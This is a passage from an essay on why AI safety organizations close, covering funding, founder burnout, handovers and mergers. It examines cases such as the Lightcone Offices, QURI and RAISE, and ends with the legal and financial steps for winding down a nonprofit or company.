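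Those companies had investors who could recruit and pay an experienced manager. A two-person safety group that loses a founder is more like the small Norwegian firms. A larger group may be able to carry on, as the Center for AI Policy did for a year after its first chief executive left. Coordinal survived its first split because Mehta quickly found another partner. After the second, he had to finish the platform, run the tests and seek funding by himself, and he stopped within weeks.

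## Closing by choice: mergers, handovers and better uses of people's time

Some organizations close while their leaders still have the money and energy to go on, because the leaders decide that the work isn't worth continuing or that they could do more good in another job. Shimi stopped Refine partly for that reason, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers came to think their time was better spent elsewhere. Outsiders can check whether an organization ran out of money more easily than they can check a decision like this, which depends on guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

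### What others would do anyway

A founder deciding whether to close an organization has to estimate what it adds beyond what others would do without it, and compare that with what its people and money could add elsewhere. For example, a training programme might take 20 people a year, 14 of whom would find places in other programmes if it closed, so it adds only six. If its two trainers joined a larger programme, that programme could take ten more people. Closing would therefore increase the number of people trained by four a year.

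That result depends on the other programmes having empty places. If they are full, the 14 can only get in by displacing 14 other applicants, and closing would mean ten fewer people are trained. Founders can easily miss this because they hear when their own applicants find places but never meet the applicants who were displaced.

The same correction applies to a founder's next job. If a large AI lab hires the founder for a post that several good candidates wanted, the founder adds only the difference between their own work and what the next-best candidate would have done, though that might still be a lot.

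A founder who closes an organization often can't decide where its remaining money goes. The funder may want the unspent part of a grant back, and could then spend it on something better or worse, or not spend it. The founder can ask the funder about this, and can ask other programmes how many more people they would take. Without answers, a founder will probably be too optimistic about the alternatives if they are tired of the work, and too pessimistic if they love it.

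### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone's team closed a busy workplace. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reprints the internal messages from January 2023 in which Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, and his colleague Ben Pace explained why. Between 500 and 600 people had used the offices, including guests and people who came only for parties. Three organizations had their main office there: the research groups FAR and AI Impacts, and Encultured AI, the company that had planned a video game. Participants in the SERI MATS training programme also worked there for about two and a half months at a time.

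The team spent about $70,000 a month on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors. Including roughly $75,000 a year of Lightcone's own staff time, the total was about $1.4 million a year, or a little under $1,200 a month for each of 100 regular members. The true cost may have been higher. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the offices' operating costs for 2022 at $3 million, and Habryka, who was answering questions about Lightcone's finances there, didn't dispute the figure.

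The team paid about one and a half times what an ordinary lease would have cost, a difference of about $23,000 a month. They had started in a WeWork, a serviced office, because they wanted to find out quickly whether anyone would use the space. They opened within three weeks instead of negotiating a one- or two-year lease, and later stayed partly so that they could still leave at two months' notice. If they had taken an ordinary lease and closed with a year still to run, they could have owed up to $560,000.

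Habryka had supported the offices because he believed that the people using them belonged to a community broadly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He reasoned that giving them desks, meals and company would speed up good work. He had doubted that belief for some time, and by January 2023 he thought the community might well be doing harm. He could no longer justify spending Lightcone's money and effort on helping the community grow while paying so little attention to which people it was helping.

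The collapse of FTX made his doubts much stronger. He saw the fraud as an extreme case of habits he had noticed elsewhere in effective altruism, such as a loose attitude to honesty. But he had written down much of his case in October 2022, before FTX failed, so he wasn't just reacting to the scandal.

Many of those earlier reasons concerned AI. Habryka thought that people worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI had mostly made people keener to build it. He also guessed that safety researchers' work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had made AI products easier to sell and so attracted investment. These claims are hard to test, because companies wanted useful products anyway and someone else might have developed the same method a year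 or two later. Habryka felt that the community had greatly affected the speed of AI development, but he was quite uncertain whether the world would be better off without the three companies.

He also worried that the offices had created an inner circle based on things he didn't care about. He had given in to pressure to keep out people who were interesting but socially awkward, and thought this was probably "a terrible mistake". He admitted that some of his gloom might be ordinary discomfort with his community becoming more professional and less familiar.

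Habryka could reasonably close the offices without believing that they were probably harmful. Suppose, using invented figures, that they did $3 million worth of good a year if he was right to trust the community, and $3 million worth of harm if he was wrong. At a cost of $1.4 million, he would have had to be about 73% sure that his trust was justified before the offices were worth running. Running a project that might do serious damage takes much more confidence than running one that might only waste money.

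Pace shared many of these doubts, but several of his reasons for closing did not depend on his opinion of the people in the building. Lightcone had bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, with a loan of about $16.5 million from Jaan Tallinn, and was renovating it. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in an office, and ideally half, to understand how it was working, so two sites took a lot of his time. An office was also hard to experiment with, because members mostly wanted a desk and to be left alone.

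He was disappointed by what people did with the space. Outside a few groups, members took little interest in helping one another improve, and he saw few new collaborations between people who hadn't known each other for years. He would rather have met the SERI MATS participants at a four-day workshop and then invited a few to stay than given them all desks for two and a half months.

Pace also objected to how the team chose members. Some got in because Lightcone's staff respected their work, but over the last year he had relied much more on whether a person or organization had good standing in the wider community, such as support from a major funder. He no longer trusted that standing. He thought many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people, and that the community was calling some researchers great even though they had done little.

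That complaint was at least as much a reason to shrink the office and tighten admission as to close it. The team could have asked most members to leave and kept the rest, but that would have been a painful way to treat people who had done nothing wrong, and Pace would still have had two sites to look after. He had already said he wanted to build a continuing series of events and workshops for different audiences, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers. Lighthaven, the venue Lightcone's team went on to run, is fairly close to what he described.

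In 2025 a reader asked why Lightcone was prioritizing Lighthaven after deciding that its offices might be harmful. A member of the team replied that they had always believed in shared physical spaces but had lost faith in the community their first one served. The team also thinks that charging for Lighthaven makes people less inclined to flatter the hosts. Customers who pay also show that they value the space, whereas free desks attract anyone who finds them slightly useful. But charging shuts out people with good ideas and no money.

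The team may have judged the offices without knowing enough about them. Pace interviewed the heads of the three resident organizations and 13 other members, for 45 minutes each on average. He asked mainly how closure would affect them, which suggests that he and Habryka had already mostly decided to close. He learned of several good effects of the offices that he hadn't known about, and became more hopeful about building similar things in future. Holding these twelve hours of interviews six months earlier would have given both men a better idea of what they were giving up, though it might not have changed Habryka's mind about the community.

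Money may have mattered more than the two men said in their messages. Habryka said the FTX Future Fund had provided a good part of Lightcone's income in 2022. That income was gone by the time he announced the closure. Neither man mentioned a shortage, and Lightcone was still paying for a large renovation, so the loss doesn't replace the reasons they gave. But it would have made the offices harder to afford.

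### QURI and its founder's new job

QURI's founder moved to Google DeepMind in 2026 because, after long thought, he decided he could do more good there than at QURI. He felt short of money for computing and had become more worried that powerful AI would arrive soon. QURI dates from 2019, so it is older than the organizations in the table of documented cases.

Three of QURI's tools will stay online: Guesstimate, for calculations with uncertain quantities; Squiggle Hub, where people share models written in QURI's own estimation language; and RoastMyPost, a later project. QURI will pay for hosting, install security updates and review outsiders' contributions when it can, but it won't develop the tools much further. It has been promised enough money to cover this maintenance for at least four years. QURI will formally end two forecasting sites, Foretold and Metaforecast, which haven't worked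 properly for some time. The founder remains president of the board, and a couple of contractors work part-time.

This arrangement keeps most of what outsiders used but gives up the research. How much is lost depends on whether anyone else would have done that research, and few funders were interested in it. The FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving both took an interest in forecasting, but neither programme lasted long. The founder left a field where almost nobody would replace him for one where other people probably wanted his job. That counts against the move, but a larger computing budget and a more urgent problem could easily outweigh it.

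One reader offered to take QURI over and turn it into an incubator for new projects, at a cost of about $1 million over two years. The founder saw little advantage in this over starting a new organization, because QURI had a name and a small community that knew its history, but no staff and little intellectual property. He had also found it hard to raise even the much smaller amounts he usually asked funders for. Someone who wanted to develop Guesstimate or Squiggle would have had a better reason to take over, because that software already existed and had users.

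### Handing a programme to someone else

An organization may also hand over a programme because it thinks another organization would run it better. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) closed its programme for funding university AI safety groups and passed the funding of most such groups to Kairos, a field-building nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's staff said they valued student groups as much as ever. They thought that the organizers needed more active support than a large funder had given them, and that Kairos had a good record of providing it.

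Kairos already did related work. It had been set up to run two existing programmes, one of which came from the Centre for Effective Altruism and mentored student organizers. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an earlier grant of $886,285 for advising, workshops and mentorship for AI safety groups, so Open Philanthropy's staff had a chance to see how Kairos worked before trusting it with the rest.

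Kairos announced that the standard for admission would be similar, with slightly different criteria, and that student groups would get about as much money as before. Each group would receive $500 to start, then further funding based on a budget drawn up with a mentor. Organizers who wanted money without mentoring could apply separately at any time of year. Groups without a legal entity would work through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity acting as fiscal sponsor. It would give them a payment card with a spending limit, so students would not have to keep grant money in personal bank accounts and explain it to the tax authorities.

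Kairos hadn't settled how it would pay graduate students, but it said the sponsor might hire them as employees or contractors. Student visas and university scholarships may restrict paid work, so a student who could easily accept a stipend as a grant might have trouble accepting it as a wage.

The students probably gained from having money and advice in one place, but they also became more dependent on one organization's opinion of them. Before, a group that Kairos didn't want to mentor could still ask Open Philanthropy for funds, but now Kairos decides on both.

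The AI Safety Fund changed hands for a less happy reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. The fund pays outside researchers to study and test advanced AI models. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy that had worked on climate, public health and other subjects since 1997, ran it for the forum.

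In May 2025 Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was "out of runway" and would close by the end of September. It blamed changes in US policy and an already weak financial position. Meridian therefore had to give up the AI Safety Fund, but the Frontier Model Forum could choose who would run it next. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Forum took over the management itself after Meridian's announcement, which it dates to June.

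The grants continued, and in December 2025 the Forum named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, to share over $5 million. They included Apollo Research, for tools to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and SecureBio, for tests of whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The calls for proposals had gone out in late 2024, so some applicants waited about a year. Nobody has said how much of that delay came from the change of manager.

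The fund became less independent of the companies. According to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, Meridian ran the fund independently, but the current page lists the Forum as managing it directly. The original plan, described in the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, also included an advisory committee of independent experts. Researchers who want a grant from the fund to publish unflattering tests of a company's models must now apply to a body that the company helped to found.

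The separation was never complete. Meridian Institute said from the start, in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), that it would draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies. The recipients named in December include groups known for testing those companies' models, so there is no sign that the Forum avoided awkward research. But its plan to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" gives it a lot of say over which questions researchers ask. Arranging a different outside manager would have taken longer but protected the fund better.

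### What a merger has to settle

A merger combines everything two organizations have, including their debts and disagreements. None of the five closures in the table was a merger. The closest example among London's training programmes is LASR Labs, a 13-week course in which teams of three or four people write a research paper. Its organizers say they previously ran it as AI Safety Hub Labs. It later became part of Arcadia Impact, which runs several field-building programmes, and Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* lists it among the projects that a grant of about £1.26 million would support.

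That history shows that a course changed its name and found a host organization, but it doesn't establish that two organizations merged. The course seems to have come through the change well. Four of its five teams in 2023 had papers accepted at workshops or conferences, and a later round drew about 500 applications. Arcadia Impact had also changed its name, after operating for over a year as London EA Hub, so a name change alone is little evidence that one organization has joined another.

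Two organizations that want to merge must first agree on who will lead. Each usually has a director, and many small groups also have someone who handles accounts and contracts, so a merger of two four-person teams can leave two people without an obvious job. The boards may appoint joint directors, but this postpones the choice of a single leader until the two disagree about something important. Staff need to know whether their pay and holidays will change. Foreign employees may also need new permits, because many work visas tie the holder to one employer.

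A merged organization's name matters most to people outside it. Donors, applicants and politicians may trust one of the original organizations and have never heard of the other. Keeping the better-known name preserves that trust, but staff from the other organization may feel, perhaps rightly, that they have been taken over.

Restricted donations cause a more technical problem, because the merged organization generally has to spend them on the purpose the donor chose or get permission to change it. If two groups have $600,000 between them and spend $50,000 a month, they appear to have a year's runway. But if $250,000 of that is only for a course that costs $10,000 a month, the other $350,000 has to cover $40,000 a month and will last less than nine months. The merged group would then be unable to pay most of its staff, even with about $160,000 left for the course. Tax status can add another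 restriction, since a 501(c)(3) charity can't simply give its money to a 501(c)(4) for lobbying.

Mergers can fail even after everyone has agreed on these points. Small groups save little by merging. Two organizations might save $40,000 a year by sharing an accountant and an insurance policy, then spend most of the first year's savings on lawyers. A funder that used to give each of them $200,000 may not give the combined group $400,000. A group with three months of cash will probably run out of money before the lawyers finish, so it would do better to hand over its best programme, help one or two staff move with it, and close the rest.

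### Fewer independent approaches

If organizations keep closing because someone else is better placed, the field may end up with a few large bodies that all think alike. If two programmes each have an independent 30% chance of finding a valuable new approach, there is a 51% chance that at least one will. A single programme with both budgets would need a 51% chance of its own to do as well. Extra staff and better management might achieve that, but a founder who compares only the quality of the two programmes will miss the value of a separate attempt.

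The 51% applies only if the programmes are independent. Refine and other programmes for alignment researchers recruited from much the same websites, so they were likely to attract similar people and miss the same ones. Two courses with the same reading list, applicants and funder are more like one large course, so the field loses little when one of them closes.

Habryka believed that his offices had made people's thinking less independent. He said many people in alignment had told him they thought more clearly after getting away from Berkeley or the centre of the community, though he wasn't sure their work had improved. If he was right, closing the offices could have led to more varied thinking in the field. It could also have left some researchers working alone at home with nobody to correct their mistakes. Nobody appears to have checked which effect was more common.

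Relying on the same funder may reduce independence more than any merger. Joe Hardie, Arcadia's co-director, praised Open Philanthropy in an interview but said that depending so heavily on one funder was a big risk because its priorities could change. When one organization runs several programmes, a single refusal from a funder can endanger them all. Separating them doesn't necessarily help. Generality Labs, which works on AI evaluations, left Arcadia to become its own organization in July 2026, but its $4.4 million in seed funding came from Coefficient Giving, the new name for Open Philanthropy.

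## How far the stated reasons can be trusted

Most of what outsiders know about these closures comes from the people who ran the organizations. Their statements are good evidence of the immediate cause, since a founder knows when the money ran out and colleagues would notice an invented story. But almost any organization that can't pay its staff could cite "lack of funding." That explanation leaves open why funders declined, why the work cost so much, and whether the founder still wanted to do it.

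Much larger charities leave the same gap in their explanations. Hull House, a famous social-service charity in Chicago, gave nearly 300 employees and more than 60,000 yearly clients less than a week's notice that it was closing. Its board chairman explained that it owed about $3 million to vendors and landlords and that the debt was growing, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Nonprofit Deaths*. The debt explains why Hull House had to close, but not how such a well-known institution came to owe so much. The article considers mismanagement as a possible answer.

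### What founders and funders leave out

A founder can leave out a lot without writing anything untrue. Staff of a closed organization usually look for work in the same small field, so a founder who blames a colleague may keep that person from getting a job, and one who blames a funder could lose the next grant. Mehta gave only "standard reasons" for the splits at Coordinal. That was fair to two people who couldn't answer in his post, but readers learned almost nothing about why the partnerships failed.

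RAISE, which tried to build an online course in AI safety and stopped in 2019, is a similar case. In the *RAISE post-mortem*, its founder withheld the name of a research organization that had stopped funding the project, because it had asked him to. He also thanked 20 people by name and said he was open to joining someone else's venture. All of that is reasonable, but a founder who is thanking supporters and looking for partners is unlikely to criticize them in the same post.

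Admissions against the writer's own interest deserve more trust. Shimi gave Refine zero out of five on its main aim. Williams criticized hiring at the Center for AI Policy even though he wanted someone to found a successor. AI Safety Support's founder admitted to burnout although at least one reader was ready to blame money alone. But self-criticism can still be wrong, because a founder may find it easier to admit a mistake that better planning would fix than to accept that the idea could never have worked.

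Funders seldom publish their own accounts. Open Philanthropy's email to the Center became public only because Green-Lowe released it. More often, readers have only a founder's memory of what a tactful grantmaker said. RAISE's founder asked the people who had turned him down what version of the project they would fund. He recalled that they agreed strongly with its vision but thought the product wasn't coming together. This praise may have been sincere or a kind way to begin a refusal.

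### Would a grant have changed the decision?

Lack of money was decisive if the founders would have carried on had a funder offered them a full year's budget, without conditions, on the day they decided to close. This holds even if the organization had other problems. If they would have closed anyway, something else was enough to end the work. Nobody can run this test, but what founders said about money, whether they kept asking for it, and what they did next often provide evidence of what they would have done.

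| Organization or project | Who gives the account | Reason stated | Conflicting account or evidence | Would a full grant have reversed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkose | Its staff | No grant from any major funder | None known; the funders gave little or no explanation | Almost certainly |
| Center for AI Policy | Green-Lowe, its director, and Williams, a research fellow | Funders turned it down | The two men disagree about why; Open Philanthropy doubted its political skill | Yes |
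| Coordinal Research | Mehta, the last founder | Exhaustion, fundraising, too wide a scope, competition | None known | Probably in February 2026, but not by April |
| AI Safety Support | Its founder | Burnout and lack of money | A commenter blamed money alone | Probably not for long |
| QURI | Its founder | He could do more good at Google DeepMind | None known, though he had found it hard to raise money | Unclear |
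| Lightcone Offices | Habryka and Pace | Doubts about the community; the offices took too much attention | Lightcone had lost its FTX income, though neither man cited a shortage | Probably not |
| AISafety.com (startup) | Elverlin | A lost client, Microsoft's plans, the GPT-4 results | None known | No |
| Refine | Shimi | It missed its main aim; he had better uses for his time | All five participants said they would highly recommend it | No |
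| Encultured AI's video game | Critch, who explained only the move to health care | None given for stopping the game | A reader had predicted that the founders would give up | Unknown |

The Center is the clearest case of an organization that more money would have kept open, because Green-Lowe was still inviting donors to pay for a restart more than a year after he laid off most of the staff. But that doesn't explain why the money stopped. Green-Lowe blamed funders' priorities, while Williams put more weight on the Center's own mistakes, though on either view $1.6 million would have kept it open for another year. Which explanation is better depends on whether the same funders would have paid for a more experienced team, and their grants to other advocacy groups suggest that some would have. Nobody outside the funders can answer the equivalent question about Arkose.

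A founder's denial that lack of money caused a closure can also mislead, because a shortage may have harmed the organization before it closed. AI Safety Support's founder might have answered differently six months earlier, before he had waited so long that he gave up.

In February, Mehta could truthfully have named money as the reason for closing Coordinal, but by April he had lost interest while waiting for Coefficient Giving's decision and could truthfully have named exhaustion.

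QURI is the hardest case to judge, because a grant could have paid for the computing its founder wanted but wouldn't have made him less worried that powerful AI would arrive soon. Even for Arkose, a year's funding would only have postponed the problem, since its staff would have had to return to the same funders a year later, whether or not they had better evidence.

### RAISE and a founder who changed his mind

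RAISE's founder gave three reasons for quitting in one sentence: he had run out of money, had come to think the project less important than he'd believed, and was quite tired. He and his team had spent about two years on the course. More than 80 volunteers signed up at first, but most didn't turn up consistently, so he gradually began paying people instead. The money covered roughly one full-time worker on a low wage. He never had more than two months of funding left, and he spent nearly all his time on overhead while others wrote the material.

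After about a year, the project moved to the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which offers free or cheap board to people doing this kind of work. The team grew to the equivalent of about four full-time people and soon had a first version of the course. Then the research organization stopped its trial funding, and the LTFF refused the project a grant.

The three reasons are hard to separate because the funding refusals affected at least two of them. The refusals left RAISE without money and persuaded its founder that experienced people in the field didn't think it was worth funding. Another insider told him that AI safety needed better research more than it needed more researchers. A full grant would have solved the money problem and eased his doubts by showing him that people he respected valued the course, but he would still have been tired.

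The people who turned RAISE down tentatively offered him a personal grant to step back and think about what AI safety needed. He declined for the sake of his longer-term career and took a job as a software developer at a bank. His refusal shows that an offer of money wasn't enough to keep him working in the field at that point, but he might still have accepted a grant to continue the course, since this one wasn't for RAISE.

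In November 2021 he added a note at the top of the post. A newer course, AGI Safety Fundamentals in Cambridge, looked likely to succeed, and he asked why RAISE hadn't. He was surprised to conclude that the main difference was the reading material, rather than funding, time or more senior staff. The Cambridge team used existing material, whereas RAISE had tried to write its own, which took far more work. He was "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of this.

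The note is consistent with his three reasons for quitting, which explain why he stopped when he did. The note adds why the project had used up so much time and money by then. Its argument rests on a comparison with one other course, which was still new, and some of the material the Cambridge team used may not have existed when RAISE began. Still, although he wrote frankly a few months after closing, he came to believe two years later that he had missed the most important mistake. When a reader asked why the project had seemed a good idea, he gave several reasons and added, "I'm not very good at knowing my true motivations."

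### How other nonprofits explain their closures

Researchers have studied such accounts since the 1990s. For *Tales From the Grave* (1996), Hager, Galaskiewicz, Bielefeld and Pins interviewed managers of defunct nonprofits and found that it could be hard even to decide whether an organization had closed. *How Nonprofits Close* (Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz, 2005) drew on the same study, which followed 229 charities around Minneapolis and St. Paul from 1980–81 until 1994.

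Hager spoke to people from 31 of the closed charities. He asked an open question about what had happened and interrupted as little as possible. For 21 of the 31, he spoke to only one person, and several of the charities had closed more than ten years earlier.

The researchers broke each story into events and used software that prompted them to consider whether one event had helped to cause another. One arts group's story began when its codirectors divorced, which left the group short of staff and led one of them to move away. Both contributed to the closure. The researchers then sorted hundreds of such events into 31 categories and looked for patterns that several organizations shared. The divorce, for example, was categorized as internal conflict.

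A financial crisis appeared in only 15 of the 31 stories. Departures, conflict or fading commitment among insiders appeared in 24, and loss of outside support in 21. When Duckles and colleagues removed financial crisis from their most detailed model, it still fit all ten organizations that it had fit before. They took this as a sign that a financial crisis was neither necessary nor sufficient for a nonprofit to close.

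The result makes money look less important than it probably was. The researchers counted a financial crisis only if an organization couldn't pay its bills or had a financial scandal. They put shrinking grants and donations in a separate category, loss of outside support, which stayed in the model. Arkose's closure could have gone in either category. None of the 31 survived, so we can't tell from them how often organizations get through the same troubles.

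The researchers never felt that anyone was deliberately distorting a story, but they were cautious because many interviewees had taken the blame for the closure. Where Hager found a second witness, the two sometimes disagreed about particular events. Interviewees might also have left out events that did not seem important to them.

Many people said the end had happened almost by itself. One said the organization had "withered on the vine". Duckles and colleagues concluded that most of these closures had met little resistance. That may be right, but ten years could also have softened people's memories, and those with the worst memories may have refused to talk. Hager couldn't find anyone from another six closed organizations, or couldn't persuade them to talk.

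Searing (2020), in *Life, Death, and Zombies*, looked at organizations closer in size to an AI safety startup. She studied eight mental health nonprofits in three New York State cities. All gained their tax exemption between 2000 and 2012 and took in $150,000 or less in at least one year. She interviewed a current or former director of each for one to two hours and checked the nonprofits' financial filings and social media.

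She found that when organizations had money trouble, it seemed to be a symptom of deeper problems. Both organizations whose directors described severe internal conflict had stopped operating, one of them permanently. The one that closed permanently also had the most satisfied clients. Arkose's good feedback therefore doesn't prove that its funders made a mistake, since users can be happy with a service that its funders consider too expensive or its staff can't sustain.

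Searing's eight cases, only one of them a complete closure, can't establish why small nonprofits usually close. She also recognized that a bad ending might distort a director's memory of what came before. She thought this unlikely, partly because her interviewees described conflicts from well before the end, but a bad ending could have distorted those memories too.

Neither study gives much evidence of how often lack of money closes a young research group. Most of the closed Minnesota charities had few or no paid staff, and their average age at closure was 13 years. Volunteers can keep meeting after a grant ends, but a research group that pays salaries and has two possible funders may have to stop within weeks. One director in Searing's study did describe a problem that AI safety founders would recognize. An organization needs credibility to grow, but "credibility goes to those who have grown".

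The studies' warnings about witnesses apply better to AI safety closures, most of which also have a single witness, usually the person in charge. AI safety founders tend to write within months, so their memories are fresher than those of people looking back over a decade. But they write in public, where funders and future employers will read them, whereas Hager's interviewees spoke privately about organizations that few people still cared about. The Center for AI Policy's closure is unusually well documented, with accounts from two insiders who disagree and an email from a funder.

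### Closures that leave no statement

Some organizations close without anyone publishing an account, and directories are slow to be updated. On 25 March 2026, the AISafety.com map still listed Coordinal as an active research group, although Mehta had stopped work in February. The listing was defensible because he was still waiting for Coefficient Giving's answer, and it shows how hard it is to date a closure. The same edition included AI Safety Support, which had closed nearly three years earlier, as the host of a list of links. It no longer listed Arkose or the Center for AI Policy as active.

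Bryce Robertson, who helps maintain AISafety.com, has written that lists of courses, funders and local groups generally go out of date. Until recently, he and his colleagues updated entries mostly when they heard about changes. They have since scheduled regular checks of every entry. That should catch more closed projects, but a website can stay up long after the people behind it have left. The map's "graveyard" of discontinued projects may miss closures for the same reason.

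Official records are no more reliable. The United States has no definitive list of closed nonprofits, and researchers often treat several years of missing tax reports as a sign that an organization has closed. Searing used such filings to sort her eight organizations into four "living" and four "dead". When she interviewed their directors, she found that only one of the "dead" nonprofits had closed. One was still operating, one had re-formed as a new organization with mostly the same people, and one, which she called a "zombie", still existed but no longer pursued its mission. One of the "living" nonprofits had lost its tax exemption and regained it.

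Nonprofit tax records would also miss several AI safety closures. The Lightcone Offices were part of a larger organization, and Coordinal and AISafety.com were companies. The Center for AI Policy kept its corporation. Arkose was a nonprofit that closed completely, but a researcher who waited for three years of missing reports might not count it until 2028. Commercial and charitable databases don't make up for these omissions, because they concentrate on organizations that donors can still support. Innovators Magazine points out that defunct nonprofits almost disappear from them.

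Nobody can calculate how often AI safety organizations close without a list of those founded. If a search of forum posts and directories found 20 closures, that would be 20% of 100 new organizations but 8% of 250. If another 20 had closed without telling anyone, the true rates would be 40% and 16%.

A usable closure rate has to be calculated from a list of organizations drawn up before any of them closed. The Minnesota researchers had such a list and found that 39 of their 229 charities, or 17%, closed over about 14 years. That figure doesn't apply to AI safety startups, because the charities had already survived long enough to be on the original list. But someone could use the same method by listing every new organization that an incubator or small-grants fund backed in 2023 and contacting each founder three years later. The list would still miss projects that never won any backing, which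 are probably the ones most likely to stop quietly.

Silent closures also skew the reasons that outsiders hear. A founder who ran out of money can say so without embarrassing anyone, but two founders who fell out may agree to write nothing. Conflict between colleagues is therefore probably more common among AI safety closures than published accounts suggest.

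## What an orderly wind-down requires

An organization that closes has to pay its staff, settle its bills and decide what happens to its remaining money and work. This takes cash and attention, and a failing organization is short of both, so the board has to plan the wind-down while the organization still has enough of each.

### Setting the trigger in advance

The board can decide early how much cash it would need to close properly, and start closing if the balance falls to that amount. This illustrative budget is for a nonprofit with four employees.

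| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two months' notice for four staff at $8,000 a month each | $64,000 |
| Final accounts and filings | $10,000 |
| Archive hosting | $2,000 |
| Contingency of 10% | $7,600 |
| Total | $83,600 |

If the nonprofit spends $45,000 a month, it must start closing with nearly two months of cash in hand. With $270,000 in the bank, it can cover six months of spending but has only about four months before it must start closing, so it could not wait for a funder that takes five months to decide.

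The budget assumes that all spending except salaries stops on the day of the decision. Salaries make up $32,000 of the $45,000 monthly spending. If the other $13,000 goes on a lease and services that need two months' notice, the total rises to $112,200, or about two and a half months of spending. Giving staff one month's notice would cut the original total to $48,400, but they would have half as long on full pay to find new jobs.

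A fixed trigger could close an organization just before a grant arrives. Suppose the nonprofit is down to $83,600 and expects a funder's answer in a month. Waiting would cost $45,000 and leave $38,600. After paying for accounts, filings and hosting, it could give its staff about 25 days' pay instead of two months'. Waiting may be worth it if the grant is likely, but the staff would bear most of the loss, so the board should ask them first.

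The Center for AI Policy started late by this standard. When Green-Lowe appealed to the public with 30 days left, the center had $150,000, enough for a little over one month of normal spending.

Once an organization can't pay its bills, the law limits what its board may do. *Improving your charity's finances*, from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, explains that a charity may be insolvent if it can't pay its debts when they are due or if its assets don't cover its liabilities. The commission's *What to do if your charitable company or CIO is insolvent* warns that trustees could break the rules on wrongful trading if they keep providing services, make grants or transfer assets to another charity while creditors go unpaid. For example, trustees may be breaking the law if they give the charity's last money to an allied project, even a good one, and leave the landlord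 unpaid.

### The decision and the first announcements

The board votes to close under the organization's own rules and records its reasons in the minutes. In England and Wales, trustees need those recorded reasons for the official form, as *Remove a charity from the charities register* explains.

Staff should hear first, from someone who can tell them their last day and final pay. Funders should hear next, preferably before any public post. A funder may want its money back or agree to another use for it, and may know something that changes the decision. If AI Safety Support's founder had called the LTFF before announcing the closure, he might have learned of the fund's shortage in time to tell his other donor.

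An organization that is still appealing for money has to make clear that it hasn't closed, because donors have little reason to give if they think its closure is definite. Arkose's staff wrote in an earlier appeal that without funding they would have to wind down within weeks. One reader commented that the appeal's title had made the closure sound definite.

After the vote, the organization should stop hiring, admitting participants and signing contracts that it can't fulfil before it closes. It also needs to cancel software and cloud services that renew automatically, which are easy to miss if a former employee set them up. The Charity Commission's *How to close a charity* says trustees should check existing contracts for penalties before ending them.

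### Debts and restricted grants

An organization that is closing should pay its debts before it gives money to other organizations. These debts include wages, tax, suppliers' bills and, in many places, pay for unused holiday. The Charity Commission tells trustees to follow this order and to keep enough money for the closure itself, including any professional advice.

The board can't count restricted grants towards the general closing budget, even if they sit in the same bank account as its other money. If the nonprofit in the example has $120,000 and $50,000 of that is restricted to a training course, it has $70,000 to close with and is already $13,600 short.

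The grant agreement may specify what happens to unspent money. If it doesn't, the organization has to ask the funder, who might want a refund or let the organization pay a researcher to write up unfinished results. It should get the answer in writing, in case the person who gave it leaves the funder. In England and Wales, money held on a special trust, meaning for a purpose narrower than the charity's own, usually can't pay general debts, but it can pay expenses that the charity properly incurred in connection with that trust. A course grant might therefore cover the tutor's last month of pay but not an unrelated legal bill.

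### Legal steps for four kinds of organization

A US 501(c)(3) charity can't divide its remaining money among its founders. It must use the money for exempt purposes, usually by giving it to another 501(c)(3). It dissolves under its state's law, normally by filing articles of dissolution, and checks what notice the state attorney general or another office requires.

The organization must then file a final return with the IRS, the federal tax agency. Most organizations with paid staff use Form 990 or the shorter 990-EZ and attach Schedule N, which lists the assets they distributed, with the dates, market values and recipients. They must also disclose whether their directors, officers or key employees will help govern a recipient or have a financial interest in it, and attach certified copies of the dissolution papers to the return. A group with receipts of $50,000 or less can usually report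 its closure on a short online form, according to the IRS.

The final return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the charity closes, so a charity that closes on 31 August must file by 15 January. By then its staff have probably left, so a board member or an accountant has to complete it. One charity dissolved under state law but never filed a final return or showed where its assets had gone. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202110030* (2021) revoked its exemption from the date of its dissolution.

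In England and Wales, a charity's governing document usually determines where leftover money goes. If the charity is a company, it then applies to Companies House to be removed from the companies register, which it may do only if it has done nothing for three months except wind up. After it is removed, the trustees tell the Charity Commission.

A charitable incorporated organisation (CIO) applies directly to the Charity Commission to be dissolved. This legal form protects trustees from the charity's debts without making it a company. If the CIO's members vote at a general meeting, 75% of the votes must be in favour. The trustees then declare that they have settled or provided for every debt. Within seven days of applying, they must notify members and employees by hand or by post, not by email. The Commission normally removes the CIO from the register after three months.

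The trustees must keep the accounts and supporting records for at least six years from the end of the financial year in which they were made. The trustees also remain responsible for decisions they took in office.

A Delaware company with investors follows the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*. A majority of the whole board votes to dissolve, then the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve. The stockholders can also act without the board if all of them consent in writing. If two founders each hold half the shares, as Coordinal's did at first, either can block dissolution. If their company counts as a joint venture, either founder can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to resolve the deadlock.

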